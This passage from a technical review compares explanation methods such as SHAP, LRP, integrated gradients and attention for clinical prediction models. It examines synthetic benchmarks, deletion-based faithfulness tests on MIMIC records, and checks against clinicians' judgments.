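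The two tests also differ in the amount of planted signal. Cheong and colleagues gave each patient two or three drivers, whereas Middle Box has hundreds of informative values. The arithmetic test of LRP was closer to Cheong and colleagues' test, because only two numbers were relevant and a network had little choice about which inputs to use.

### Records with many measurements per hour

Intensive-care models often receive dozens of variables for every hour, so their input is much more like the data of Ismail and colleagues than like a list of diagnoses. If an explanation of such a model highlights potassium at 6 a.m., the choice of hour can be trusted more than the choice of potassium. A hospital could report only the hour and let the doctor look up what happened then, or it could check the variables with a second calculation such as rescaling.

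Shapley values can sometimes separate the variables too. Zhao and colleagues trained an LSTM on eight variables over 24 steps. Only two of the variables mattered, each during a short planted period, one centred on step 9 and the other on step 17. They treated every variable at every step as a separate player and compared this with coarser groupings.

| Players in the Shapley calculation | Both variables ranked on top? | Estimated centre, first variable | Estimated centre, second variable |
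|---|---|---|---|
| Whole variables | Yes | – | – |
| Stretches of time | – | – | – |
| Groups of variables over stretches of time | No | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| Single values | Yes | 9.4 | 16.4 |

A dash means the grouping can't provide the answer. In a similar test, a version of TimeSHAP's cell scores did about as well as Zhao and colleagues' own method.

Their method adds the values back in a random order, then again in the reverse order, and averages the changes. For 48 variables over 24 hours, one pair of orders takes about 2,300 model runs, and the 32 pairs they used for their main profiles would take about 74,000.

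The result is encouraging for LSTMs but doesn't settle whether the method would work in clinical practice. The estimated centres are averages over many series, and an average can be right even when individual explanations are poor. The method also explains a forecast's error, so it requires the true outcome, which a doctor doesn't have yet.

Giving each measurement its own token would restore one event per step, but none of these tests covers the very long records that result.

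### Tests in which timing carries the signal

Most of the layouts of Ismail and colleagues mark the signal with a constant shift, which lets a network succeed without learning anything about time. Turbé and colleagues therefore hid the signal in frequencies. Each sample has six variables and 500 steps. Two randomly chosen variables each contain a short burst of waves, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. The other variables may contain square waves as a distraction.

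They also trained their networks on partly corrupted data, replacing up to 80% of each series with random noise. When they later replaced the highest-scored values with noise, the networks had already been trained on similar data, so a fall in the predicted probability was more likely to reflect lost information than unfamiliar input. However, this tests explanations only for networks trained on corrupted data, and these networks may rely on more of the values in a series than an ordinary network would.

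The table shows the area under the curve of that fall, where higher is better.

| Method | LSTM, synthetic | Convolutional network, synthetic | Transformer, synthetic | LSTM, electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 | 0.348 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 | 0.326 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.156 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 | 0.262 |
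| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 | 0.165 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.099 |
| Random scores | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 | 0.088 |

The LSTM, which read each series in both directions, was again the hardest network to explain. Most methods still clearly beat random scores on it, but KernelSHAP did not. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, and here they used the same baseline, so the gap between their results must come from how they estimate it. With 3,000 inputs, KernelSHAP probably needed far more samples than it got. An analyst who sees only "SHAP" on a chart can't tell which of these results applies.

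In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) reused the frequency task with three other synthetic data sets and included attention. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve against the planted steps.

| Method | Frequency task | Sequence task, one variable | Sequence task, several variables | LowVar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
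| Raw attention weights | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Attention weighted by its gradient | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Raw attention was no better than guessing on any of the four, but attention weighted by its gradient matched or slightly beat DeepSHAP. The attention rows come from a transformer and the SHAP rows from a convolutional network, so small differences between them mean little. TimeSliver is a new network whose structure makes its predictions easy to divide among time steps. Its high scores suggest that building a model to be explainable may work better than explaining an ordinary one afterwards, though the group that designed TimeSliver reported those scores.

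### When two kinds of test disagree

An explanation that highlights the planted steps should also highlight the steps whose removal changes the prediction. To test this, Baer and colleagues made eight data sets of 150-step series in which the two classes contained the same pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at different heights or lengths. They used gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to explain two convolutional networks.

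Explanations matched the planted location better for the class with the larger pattern in seven of the eight data sets. When they were scored by removing time steps instead, they were better for the other class in six. The average rank correlation between the two scores across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the data set and class.

The disagreement may come partly from the synthetic ground truth. If the classes differ only in the length of a pattern, the ordinary values after the shorter pattern are part of the evidence for its class, because they show that the pattern has ended. The ground truth counts those values as noise. Missing events cause the same problem in health records.

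### How the score depends on the measure

Even with a sound answer key, two measures can rank the same explanations differently. *xaitimesynth* includes several, and four of them are easy to state for a health record:

- Relevance rank accuracy is set similarity under another name.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on planted events.
- The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scored event is a planted one.
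- The precision–recall area lowers the cut-off step by step and tracks precision as recall rises.

Suppose a record has five events, of which the infarction and the pneumonia are drivers, and two methods score them as follows.

| Event | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Infarction (driver) | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Pneumonia (driver) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Eye examination | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Foot pain | 0.10 | 0.19 |
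| Gap in care | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| **Relevance rank accuracy** | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Relevance mass accuracy** | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| **Pointing game** | 1 | 1 |
| **Precision–recall area** | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Method B ranks the events perfectly, but its scores are nearly equal, so a doctor would see five equally important events. Method A ranks the eye examination too high but assigns most of the attribution to the drivers.

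Random scores get a precision–recall area roughly equal to the drivers' share of the record, here 0.4. Baer and colleagues rescale the area so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, which changes method A's score from 0.83 to 0.72. Set similarity needs the same adjustment.

If the drivers are redundant and a model uses only the infarction, a faithful explanation assigns all the relevance to that event. The explanation still gets a perfect score on relevance mass and the pointing game, but rank accuracy and the precision–recall area penalise it for leaving out the pneumonia. Relevance mass is therefore fairer when a model may not need every driver, provided that the scores are proportional to each value's contribution to the prediction. That condition often failed in tests by Turbé and colleagues, where a value with a score of 0.1 out of a total of 1 usually mattered more than one with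 0.05 but did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

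## How are explanations tested on real records by removing events?

On real records, nobody knows which events drove the outcome, so researchers test an explanation against the model. They remove the events with the highest scores, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. This has become the usual check of faithfulness because it needs neither known correct answers nor a doctor's opinion. But the result depends on what replaces the removed events, and two 2026 benchmarks on hospital records seem to disagree about SHAP.

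### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two main measures in 2020 for models that read text. Comprehensiveness is the change in the prediction when the $k$ highest-scored events are removed, and sufficiency is the change when only those events are kept. If $f(x)$ is the predicted risk, $x_{-k}$ is the record without the top $k$ events and $x_{+k}$ is the record with nothing else, then

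$$
\text{Comp}_k = f(x) - f(x_{-k}), \qquad
\text{Suff}_k = f(x) - f(x_{+k}), \qquad
\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Comp}_k
$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages comprehensiveness over several removal levels, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

The record with an infarction, an eye examination and pneumonia has a predicted risk of 0.8. The risk is 0.5 with the infarction alone, 0.3 with pneumonia alone and 0.2 with neither. The eye examination has no effect on the risk. Different rankings of the three events score as follows.

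| Ranking | Comp, top 1 | Comp, top 2 | AOPC | Suff, top 1 | Suff, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction, pneumonia, eye | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pneumonia, infarction, eye | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Eye, infarction, pneumonia | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The first ranking, which is also SHAP's, does best. The last row shows the average score for a random ranking. This average is well above zero, so an AOPC of 0.25 here is worse than ranking the events at random.

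Studies use different versions of the formula. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) divides each change by the original prediction, so a fall in risk from 2% to 1% counts as 0.5 instead of 0.01. Fan and colleagues multiply comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency to get a single score. For the first ranking at one event, that score is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

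Other studies measure how much accuracy falls instead of how much the prediction changes. Jang, Kim and Yang object in *TIMING* (2025) that this makes the test depend on the true outcomes, when it should concern only the model. If a model relies on a misleading shortcut, removing the shortcut can make it more accurate, and an explanation that correctly identified the shortcut would then fail the test.

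### What replaces a removed event?

As with occlusion in the arithmetic tests, removing half of a record's measurements may change a network's output because the resulting record is unusual, regardless of which measurements were removed.

Yeo and colleagues compared three ways of removing an event from an intensive-care record:

- Delete it.
- Replace its value with the median for that variable in the training data.
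- Replace its value with the same patient's nearest measurement of that variable in time.

For a transformer that reads values sorted into bins, the average AOPC over three prediction tasks and two databases was:

| Filler | Raw attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.191 | 0.112 | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| Population median | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
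| Patient's nearest value | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Raw attention does far better than integrated gradients when events are deleted, but worse with either of the other fillers. Deleting a lactate test also removes the evidence that someone ordered it, which can itself be a sign of concern. Replacing the result with the median keeps the test and removes only the abnormal value. Yeo and colleagues also used each variable's median as the reference for integrated gradients, after finding that it gave better faithfulness scores than zeros. Their integrated gradients therefore measured how much a value's difference from the median affected the prediction, and the median filler removes that difference.

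The most extreme case is Dynamask, which learns a separate mask over the inputs for each patient. On STraTS, a transformer that takes in raw values, Dynamask scored 0.252 when inputs were deleted, two and a half times the next method's score. When they were replaced with the nearest value, it scored 0.034, about half the score of integrated gradients.

Yeo and colleagues mainly replace removed values with the nearest value because this gives the most realistic records. *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of survival over time, similarly found that values predicted from the rest of a patient's record gave more realistic trajectories than values drawn without regard to it. But realistic replacements can hide a measurement's importance. If a patient's creatinine was high all night, replacing one high value with its neighbour changes almost nothing, even if the model depends on creatinine,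 so a low score may mean only that the abnormality lasted.

### Effects that cancel

Even with a perfect filler, removing several events at once can hide their effects. Suppose an infarction raises a patient's risk by 0.3, a diuretic lowers it by 0.3 and foot pain raises it by 0.05. A correct ranking by size puts the infarction and the diuretic first, but removing both leaves the risk unchanged, so comprehensiveness is 0. If a ranking wrongly puts foot pain second, removing its top two events lowers the risk by 0.35, which gives it a higher comprehensiveness than the correct ranking.

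Jang and colleagues found this problem in models that predict death from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They masked the 10% of points that integrated gradients ranked highest. When they ranked points by signed score, so that the masked points all pushed the prediction in the same direction, 85.5% of predictions stayed the same. When they ranked points by the absolute size of the same scores, 97.4% stayed the same, which made the method look much less faithful.

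Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference, removes points one at a time and adds up the size of every change. In the example, the correct ranking gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.35. On MIMIC-III, this measure reversed the result: the ranking by size scored 0.342 and the signed ranking 0.248. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method can inflate its score by alternating between events that raise the prediction and events that lower it.

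### Retraining the model

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to avoid testing a model on records unlike those it was trained on. The analyst removes the highest-scored inputs from both the training and test examples, so that both have the same kinds of gaps, then trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Testing six methods at five removal levels requires 30 new models for each architecture and task, and every method must first explain the whole training set. Retraining also changes what the test measures. If the original model used the infarction code and the new one can use the catheterisation code instead, accuracy hardly falls, and a faithful explanation of the original model gets a poor score. Retraining therefore shows which events carry information that nothing else in the record can replace. This is useful for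 understanding a dataset but less useful for understanding the model a hospital already has.

### Six methods on three kinds of prediction

In a benchmark published in March 2026, Fan and colleagues removed events without retraining the models. They used MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, with diagnosis codes, laboratory results and the time between them as inputs. The models predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis. For each task they trained StageNet (the recurrent network), StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer, giving nine pairs of model and task. They explained only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per pair because SHAP and LIME were too slow for more.

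The table shows in how many pairs each method scored higher than a random ranking and higher than integrated gradients. Gradient-weighted attention works only on the six pairs with an attention layer. GIM is a gradient method designed for language models.

| Method | Beat random | Beat integrated gradients | Hours for 137,778 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | about 3 |
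| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 41 to 47 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 300 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | – |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 64 |

Fan and colleagues estimated the hours for SHAP and LIME on the whole mortality data set. The other two times follow from their statements that integrated gradients ran 36% faster than LIME and that gradient-weighted attention ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

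The results for DeepLIFT and LIME do not clearly show that they work on these models, because a method no better than random would win at least six of nine comparisons about a quarter of the time if the pairs were independent. Gradient-weighted attention's four wins in six are also too few to rank it above integrated gradients. One of its two losses was on the transformer that predicted length of stay, which was badly trained and reached an accuracy of only 24%, compared with 59% for StageNet. The nine wins for KernelSHAP and integrated gradients are much harder to attribute to chance.

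DeepLIFT lost to random only on models with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect a clash between its layer-by-layer rules and "self-repair", in which later parts of a network compensate for a change in an earlier part. On StageNet without attention, DeepLIFT beat random on all three tasks, so the result is not a reason to avoid it on recurrent models. (The trouble with gates is.)

The ketoacidosis task almost entirely tests explanations of negative predictions, because so few patients had the condition. The transformer's accuracy of 99.68% and F1 score of 0.094 imply that at most about 0.35% of the samples had ketoacidosis, so a random 1,000 would include at most three or four such patients.

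Fan and colleagues recommend against SHAP and LIME for deep clinical models because of the running time. That is a fair objection for a hospital that wants an explanation stored for every patient, but 300 hours for 137,778 patients is about eight seconds each, which a doctor looking at one case can probably tolerate. A global ranking needs only a sample, and averaging over 1,000 patients would take a little over two hours. The better argument against KernelSHAP in this benchmark is that integrated gradients beat it in seven of the nine pairs and took about a seventh of the time.

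### Five models of intensive-care stays

In a November 2026 paper, Yeo and colleagues used the first 48 hours of 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV, with up to 135 variables. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than a week. One model was the transformer with binned values, and another was the same transformer pretrained to forecast the next two hours. The others included HyMaTE, which combines a transformer with Mamba, a newer kind of network that reads sequences step by step; BAT, which applies attention across both times and variables; and STraTS, the transformer for raw values.

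These are the average AOPC scores when removed values are replaced with the patient's nearest value. A score of 0.060 means the prediction changed by six percentage points on average.

| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
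| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Concept dictionary | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Integrated gradients are again reliable. Outside medicine, *Position* (2026), a paper on models of DNA sequences, reports that they had the best deletion scores for most of the proteins tested, though with a lot of variation, and that no method was consistently best.

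Raw attention beat a random baseline in all 24 combinations of model, task and database where it could be tested, which is surprising given its failures on synthetic data. This may be partly because a heavily weighted event makes up a large part of the summary that reaches the output layer, so changing that event is likely to change the prediction. The deletion test ranks events by weight and ignores direction, so it doesn't penalise attention for not showing whether an event raises or lowers the prediction.

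Attention's performance depended on the model. It beat integrated gradients in five of six combinations of task and database on HyMaTE, but in none on the pretrained transformer or STraTS. Pretraining the same architecture cut attention's score from 0.053 to 0.019, while the score for integrated gradients fell much less.

Attention may fail on STraTS because each layer averages the old and new versions of an event's vector, which makes the events' vectors more and more alike. Similar vectors were also a suspected cause of attention's failure on LSTMs. Yeo and colleagues replaced the averaging with an ordinary sum followed by normalisation and retrained the model to predict death on MIMIC-III. Attention's AOPC rose from 0.010 to 0.046, while that of integrated gradients fell from 0.064 to 0.048. The test covers only one task, but it is close to a controlled experiment, and it supports the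 idea that attention weights are informative only if the vectors they weight remain distinct.

Both methods look worse on sufficiency. When the pretrained transformer predicted death on MIMIC-III, keeping only the top 10% of events by attention changed the prediction by 0.250, compared with 0.051 for a random 10%. For death prediction, integrated gradients also did no better than random on four of the five models when 10% of events were kept.

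A likely reason is that a random tenth of a record has roughly the same proportions of normal and abnormal values as the whole. The events with the largest scores are probably the unusual ones, and a record made mostly of those resembles a different patient's. The events with the largest scores can therefore matter a great deal to the prediction without being enough to reproduce it. A single combined score, like the one Fan and colleagues used, hides this difference.

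### A dictionary of clinical concepts

The "concept dictionary" in the table is Yeo and colleagues' proposed method, which scores whole clinical patterns instead of single measurements. They leave the prediction model unchanged and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal numbers from a few patterns at a time, chosen from a learned list of 1,280.

Each pattern has up to three main variables and is active in up to four time windows. One pattern combines rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output, and a language model labelled it "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria". A separate selector picks the patterns that drive a given patient's prediction. For one patient, the explanation showed kidney function declining around hour 20, more severe kidney injury around hour 33 and coma around hour 46. A doctor would have to find that sequence in a heat map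 of the same measurements, which covers 135 variables over 48 hours. All patients share the same list of patterns, so an analyst can also count how often a pattern occurs and how many patients with it die.

The dictionary had the highest AOPC on four of the five models. However, Yeo and colleagues trained the selector to choose patterns that reproduce the original prediction by themselves (sufficiency) and change it when left out (comprehensiveness). This gave the dictionary an advantage over integrated gradients and attention, which get no such training. When the patterns were ranked by activity instead of by the selector, AOPC on the first transformer fell from 0.086 to 0.037, below integrated gradients.

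The selector accounts for only part of the full method's score. On the MIMIC-III mortality task, the full method scored 0.149, but a selector trained directly on the model's internal numbers, without a dictionary, scored only 0.038. Removing the time windows barely lowered the full method's score, to 0.145, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector scored 0.155. The dictionary's particular design therefore makes explanations easier to read but not more faithful.

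The dictionary method barely beat random on STraTS because, like attention, it depends on the events' vectors staying distinct. The change to STraTS that helped attention also raised the dictionary method's score from 0.015 to 0.044.

### Do the benchmarks disagree about SHAP?

Fan and colleagues found KernelSHAP the most reliable of the black-box methods, but TimeSHAP, which is built on KernelSHAP, came near the bottom in Yeo and colleagues' benchmark. Much of this conflict disappears when both are compared with the same methods. TimeSHAP did better than random in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, task and database, and worse than integrated gradients in 29 of 30. KernelSHAP did better than random in all nine pairs and worse than integrated gradients in seven. Both benchmarks therefore suggest that sampled Shapley values contain information about the model, but usually less than integrated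 gradients do.

TimeSHAP's margins are still very small, probably in large part because of how it groups events. The test removes up to half of a patient's events in order of score, so it soon reaches events that TimeSHAP scored only as part of a group. This would explain why, for STraTS's predictions of death on MIMIC-III, TimeSHAP's comprehensiveness rose only from 0.014 with 10% of events removed to 0.019 with 50% removed, while that of integrated gradients rose from 0.037 to 0.084.

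Grouping can be a valid choice. *DynSurvX* (2026) deliberately gives one Shapley value to all of a patient's readings of a measurement, or to the readings from one period. That value can be correct for the group but useless for ranking the events inside it.

The choice of filler also affects the results. With the patient's nearest value as filler, TimeSHAP's AOPC was 15% to 52% of integrated gradients' AOPC, depending on the model. With the population median, it was 55% to 82%, and TimeSHAP ranked third among all the methods on STraTS. Fan and colleagues don't state which filler they used, so readers can't tell from their article whether it favoured KernelSHAP.

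The number of sampled subsets is harder to judge because neither group reports it for its SHAP method. In the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, LIME used 200 samples per patient, and KernelSHAP took nearly five times as long. If running the model took most of the time, KernelSHAP used about 900 subsets. That is very few for a long record, and having too few samples is probably also why KernelSHAP failed on the synthetic frequency task.

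An older study points the same way, with a complication. Li, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series*, predicted complications of surgery from up to 600 minutes of 56 variables, or as many as 33,600 values per patient. Their model passes the output of an attention layer to a recurrent one. They removed the 2,000 values that each method ranked highest:

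| Method | AOPC |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.332 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.275 |
| LIME | 0.193 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.114 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.112 |

Too few samples would explain KernelSHAP's low score. But DeepSHAP doesn't sample subsets and did no better, so something else must have been wrong too. Li and colleagues didn't include a random ranking, so their results don't show whether either version of SHAP beat chance. Their own method, which trains a simple linear model alongside the recurrent layer to explain it, scored 0.558.

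Architecture seems to explain the least. TimeSHAP scored low on all five models, and KernelSHAP beat random on recurrent networks and transformers alike.

Yeo and colleagues also tested GradientSHAP, and its AOPC was within 0.003 of the integrated gradients score in all 30 combinations. This is weak evidence for Shapley values, because both methods used the same median reference, and GradientSHAP with a single reference estimates integrated gradients. A statement that "SHAP" passed or failed a deletion test means little without the version, the reference and the number of samples.

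### Deletion tests of LRP

Neither benchmark includes LRP or a plain LSTM. The closest model to an LSTM is StageNet, a more elaborate recurrent network. The best deletion result for LRP on an LSTM is therefore still the 2019 result on film reviews, where the signal-take-all rule scored near the top of the scale. The review sentences were far shorter than most health records.

More recent work with LRP comes from neighbouring fields. *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* adapts LRP to the gates of LSTMs and GRUs that recognise a person's activity from body sensors. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applies LRP to transformers that process brain-wave recordings, and uses deletion to test global explanations as well as individual ones. For the global test, it averages relevance over many recordings to set a single order of removal, then applies that order to all 596 test recordings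 in ten steps. A hospital could test a global ranking of codes similarly, by removing the same top codes from every patient's record.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a deletion test to choose the explanation method. For each of several models of gene activity, it compares combinations of LRP rules and keeps the one whose highest-scored inputs affect the output most. The same procedure could choose between signal-take-all and the equal rule for a clinical LSTM, where the arithmetic and moneybag experiments favour different rules. The chosen rule would need a final score on new patients, because the best of several rules on one set of patients will look better there partly by luck. Any bias from the filler would also affect the choice. If the filler is the nearest value, the test could select a rule that overlooks long-lasting abnormalities.

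## Can clinical knowledge serve as the ground truth?

Deletion tests compare an explanation only with the model. Many researchers instead compare explanations with what doctors already know, using a list of risk factors, a severity score or the ratings of a panel. This tests the model and the explanation together. If a method highlights an event that no doctor would have picked, either the method has misdescribed the model or the model uses that event.

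### Risk factors for an infection

After their synthetic tests, Cheong and colleagues tried the same methods on Medicare claims, where the task was to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (*C. difficile*), a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often in hospital patients. The models used up to 30 days of events to predict infection over the following 30 days. Longer histories did not improve the predictions. The dataset had 1.4 million training examples and about 248,000 test examples, and fewer than 1% of patients had the infection.

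Cheong and colleagues compiled a list of risk factors from the literature and clinicians, and treated these as the true drivers. Both models predicted well, with a test AUC of 0.918 for XGBoost and 0.923 for the LSTM. The researchers then explained the predictions for 800 test cases, including all 160 infections, and calculated set similarity, the share of the drivers that each method found. They left out patients with none of the listed risk factors.

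| Model and method | Average set similarity | Range across patients |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.305 | 0 to 1 |
| LSTM, LRP | 0.264 | 0 to 1 |
| LSTM, dot-product attention | 0.017 | 0 to 1 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.45 | 0.419 to 0.502 |

Many of the LSTM's explanations scored zero. Many patients had only one known risk factor, so a method scored zero for such a patient if it ranked any other event first.

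In the global rankings, 12 of the LSTM's top 30 events were known risk factors, compared with 2 of XGBoost's top 24. The LSTM's list also contained hospital admissions and gaps in care. The known risk factors on it included an earlier *C. difficile* infection and two bowel operations. Since the models used only 30 days of history, the earlier infection may have been the same illness appearing again in the claims.

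Another highly ranked code, a laboratory test for traces of an infectious agent, was not on the list of risk factors. A doctor who orders such a test may already suspect an infection, so the code could be an excellent predictor without being a cause. If the LSTM relied on it, a faithful explanation would have to highlight it and would score lower as a result.

### How much of this could be chance?

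XGBoost's score of 0.45 is probably no better than a random ranking's, even though it is higher than the LSTM's 0.305. As in the synthetic tests, an explanation of XGBoost ranks the whole vocabulary, including codes the patient doesn't have. That vocabulary had about 1,000 codes, and almost half of them were risk factors. A random ranking's expected score equals the risk factors' share of the vocabulary, so if 450 of 1,000 codes were risk factors, it would be 0.45. Cheong and colleagues report neither a chance level nor the exact number of risk factors, so this is an inference from their description of the vocabulary. XGBoost's scores fit it well, because they ranged from 0.419 to 0.502, and nearly all random rankings would score between 0.40 and 0.50 with those numbers.

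The score expected by chance is harder to estimate for the LSTM, because its explanations rank only the patient's own events. It would be 0.05 for a patient with one risk factor among 20 events, far below SHAP's 0.305, but 0.5 if half of the patient's events were risk factors. The lower figure is more likely because many patients had a single risk factor. Whatever the chance score, SHAP, LRP and attention ranked the same events for the same LSTM, so their scores can be compared fairly. Attention's was much lower, which agrees with the synthetic results.

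The global counts of risk factors are lower than random selection would be expected to produce. Thirty codes drawn at random from this vocabulary would include about 14 risk factors, compared with the LSTM's 12, and 24 would include about 11, compared with XGBoost's 2. But a random draw is too crude a baseline, because the vocabulary seems to include every listed risk factor, however rare, while other codes needed at least 1,000 occurrences. A rare code affects few predictions, so its average importance is low even if it matters a great deal to the patients who have it. A fairer baseline would compare risk factors with other codes of similar frequency.

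Cheong and colleagues accept that they cannot say how correct these explanations are without a complete list of true drivers. They suggest grouping risk factors into classes and reviewing a few individual cases. Medicare's data agreement prevented them from publishing any individual explanations, so outside doctors can't review them.

### Physicians' ratings after cardiac arrest

Another approach is to ask doctors to judge the same patients without seeing the model's output. *Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting the Mortality* (2023) did this with Taiwanese insurance claims from 168,693 people who had a cardiac arrest in hospital. A deep network predicted death within 30 days of each record with an AUC of 0.711, and a version of DeepSHAP scored the diagnosis codes.

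Eight physicians rated five visits from each of 402 patients on a scale from 1 (a high probability of death within 30 days) to 4 (a very low one). Two physicians rated each visit. If their ratings differed by more than one point, two of the researchers made the final decision.

The physicians rated visits, not diagnoses, so the researchers had to convert the ratings into a ranking of codes. For each code, they took the percentage of high-risk visits that contained it and subtracted the percentage of very-low-risk visits that contained it. For SHAP they used the same formula, but counted records with a SHAP impact above 0.25 as high and those below 0.10 as low.

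| Diagnosis | Importance, physicians | Importance, SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Acute respiratory failure | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Pneumonia | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| Sepsis | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Shock | 19.8 | 32.3 |
| Acute kidney injury | 9.4 | 13.9 |
| Congestive heart failure | 8.0 | outside the top ten |
| Urinary tract infection | 365th place | 5.9 |

The same five diagnoses lead both lists, and they did so again when the physicians considered each visit together with earlier ones. This is good evidence that the network's predictions and the physicians' judgments agree on which kinds of patients are in danger. It is weaker evidence for SHAP, because the formula appears to credit every code in a high-scoring record, including codes whose own SHAP values are small. Any attribution method that gave high totals to the records of very sick patients would probably produce a similar list.

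Urinary tract infection ranked sixth for SHAP and 365th for the physicians. The researchers suspect that co-occurring conditions distorted the analysis, since many patients with this infection also had pneumonia, respiratory failure or sepsis. Sampling error alone may explain the discrepancy. The published percentages are consistent with 22 of 133 high-scoring records and 28 of 264 low-scoring ones. The difference of 5.9 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.7, so the true difference could easily be zero.

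The results also don't include how often the two physicians agreed about the same visit, so it's hard to know how closely any method could be expected to match them.

### Alerts with a recorded trigger

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, checked explanations against a hospital's alarm system rather than opinions. The system raises a red flag when a patient deteriorates and records which measurement triggered it, such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation. The models predicted whether a flag would be raised within eight hours. For each correct prediction, an explanation counted as right if its top feature came from the measurement that later triggered the flag.

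The models were XGBoost and a simple neural network that received the vital signs and summaries of them, such as their minimum and slope. Neither model was recurrent. The researchers explained both with SHAP. They also explained the neural network with deep Taylor decomposition, the framework used in the formal argument for LRP's signal-take-all rule.

| Model and method | Matched the trigger | Top feature was administrative | Matched, other cases only |
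|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor | 73% | 3% | 75% |

The last column follows from the other two and agrees with the 75–80% that Brankovic and colleagues report. The main administrative feature was length of stay, the number of days the patient had already spent in hospital. It can't trigger a red flag, so an explanation that ranks it first is always wrong by this standard, even if the model relied on it most. The models probably did rely on it, because it was one of the top two features in every global ranking. Without those cases, the three explanations do about equally well. XGBoost's 48% therefore mostly reflects how often length of stay came first and is weak evidence of how well SHAP explained the model.

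The measurement that triggers an alert is also a poor guide to which measurement the model used to predict it. A patient's pulse may rise in the morning, before a fall in blood pressure triggers an alert in the afternoon. If the model correctly predicted the alert from the pulse, a faithful explanation should attribute the prediction to the pulse, even though the alarm system records blood pressure as the trigger.

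Brankovic and colleagues argue that an explanation that is right only half the time could still help a clinician who knows little about the patient. It could, but the clinician would need to know how often it is wrong. The argument is a considered opinion rather than a finding, because they discussed the clinical implications with one specialist.

### The most transparent model agreed least with experts

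*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, a related conference paper by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, contains an unusually clear example of the problem with clinical standards. It compared global rankings with the predictors that senior healthcare administrators had suggested for children's readmission to hospital: earlier inpatient visits, earlier emergency visits, age, an index of socioeconomic status and a stay of more than a day.

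Only one of these predictors was among the top five coefficients of a logistic regression. By the researchers' count, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition each had at least three in their top five. The researchers were surprised, because regression is the type of model doctors accept most readily.

The regression's coefficients agreed least with the experts, yet they are arguably the most faithful explanation, because the regression uses them to calculate the risk. Analysts can disagree about how to rank the coefficients, since their size depends on the units of each input, but they are part of the model rather than an approximation of it. Their low score therefore reflects which predictors the regression used.

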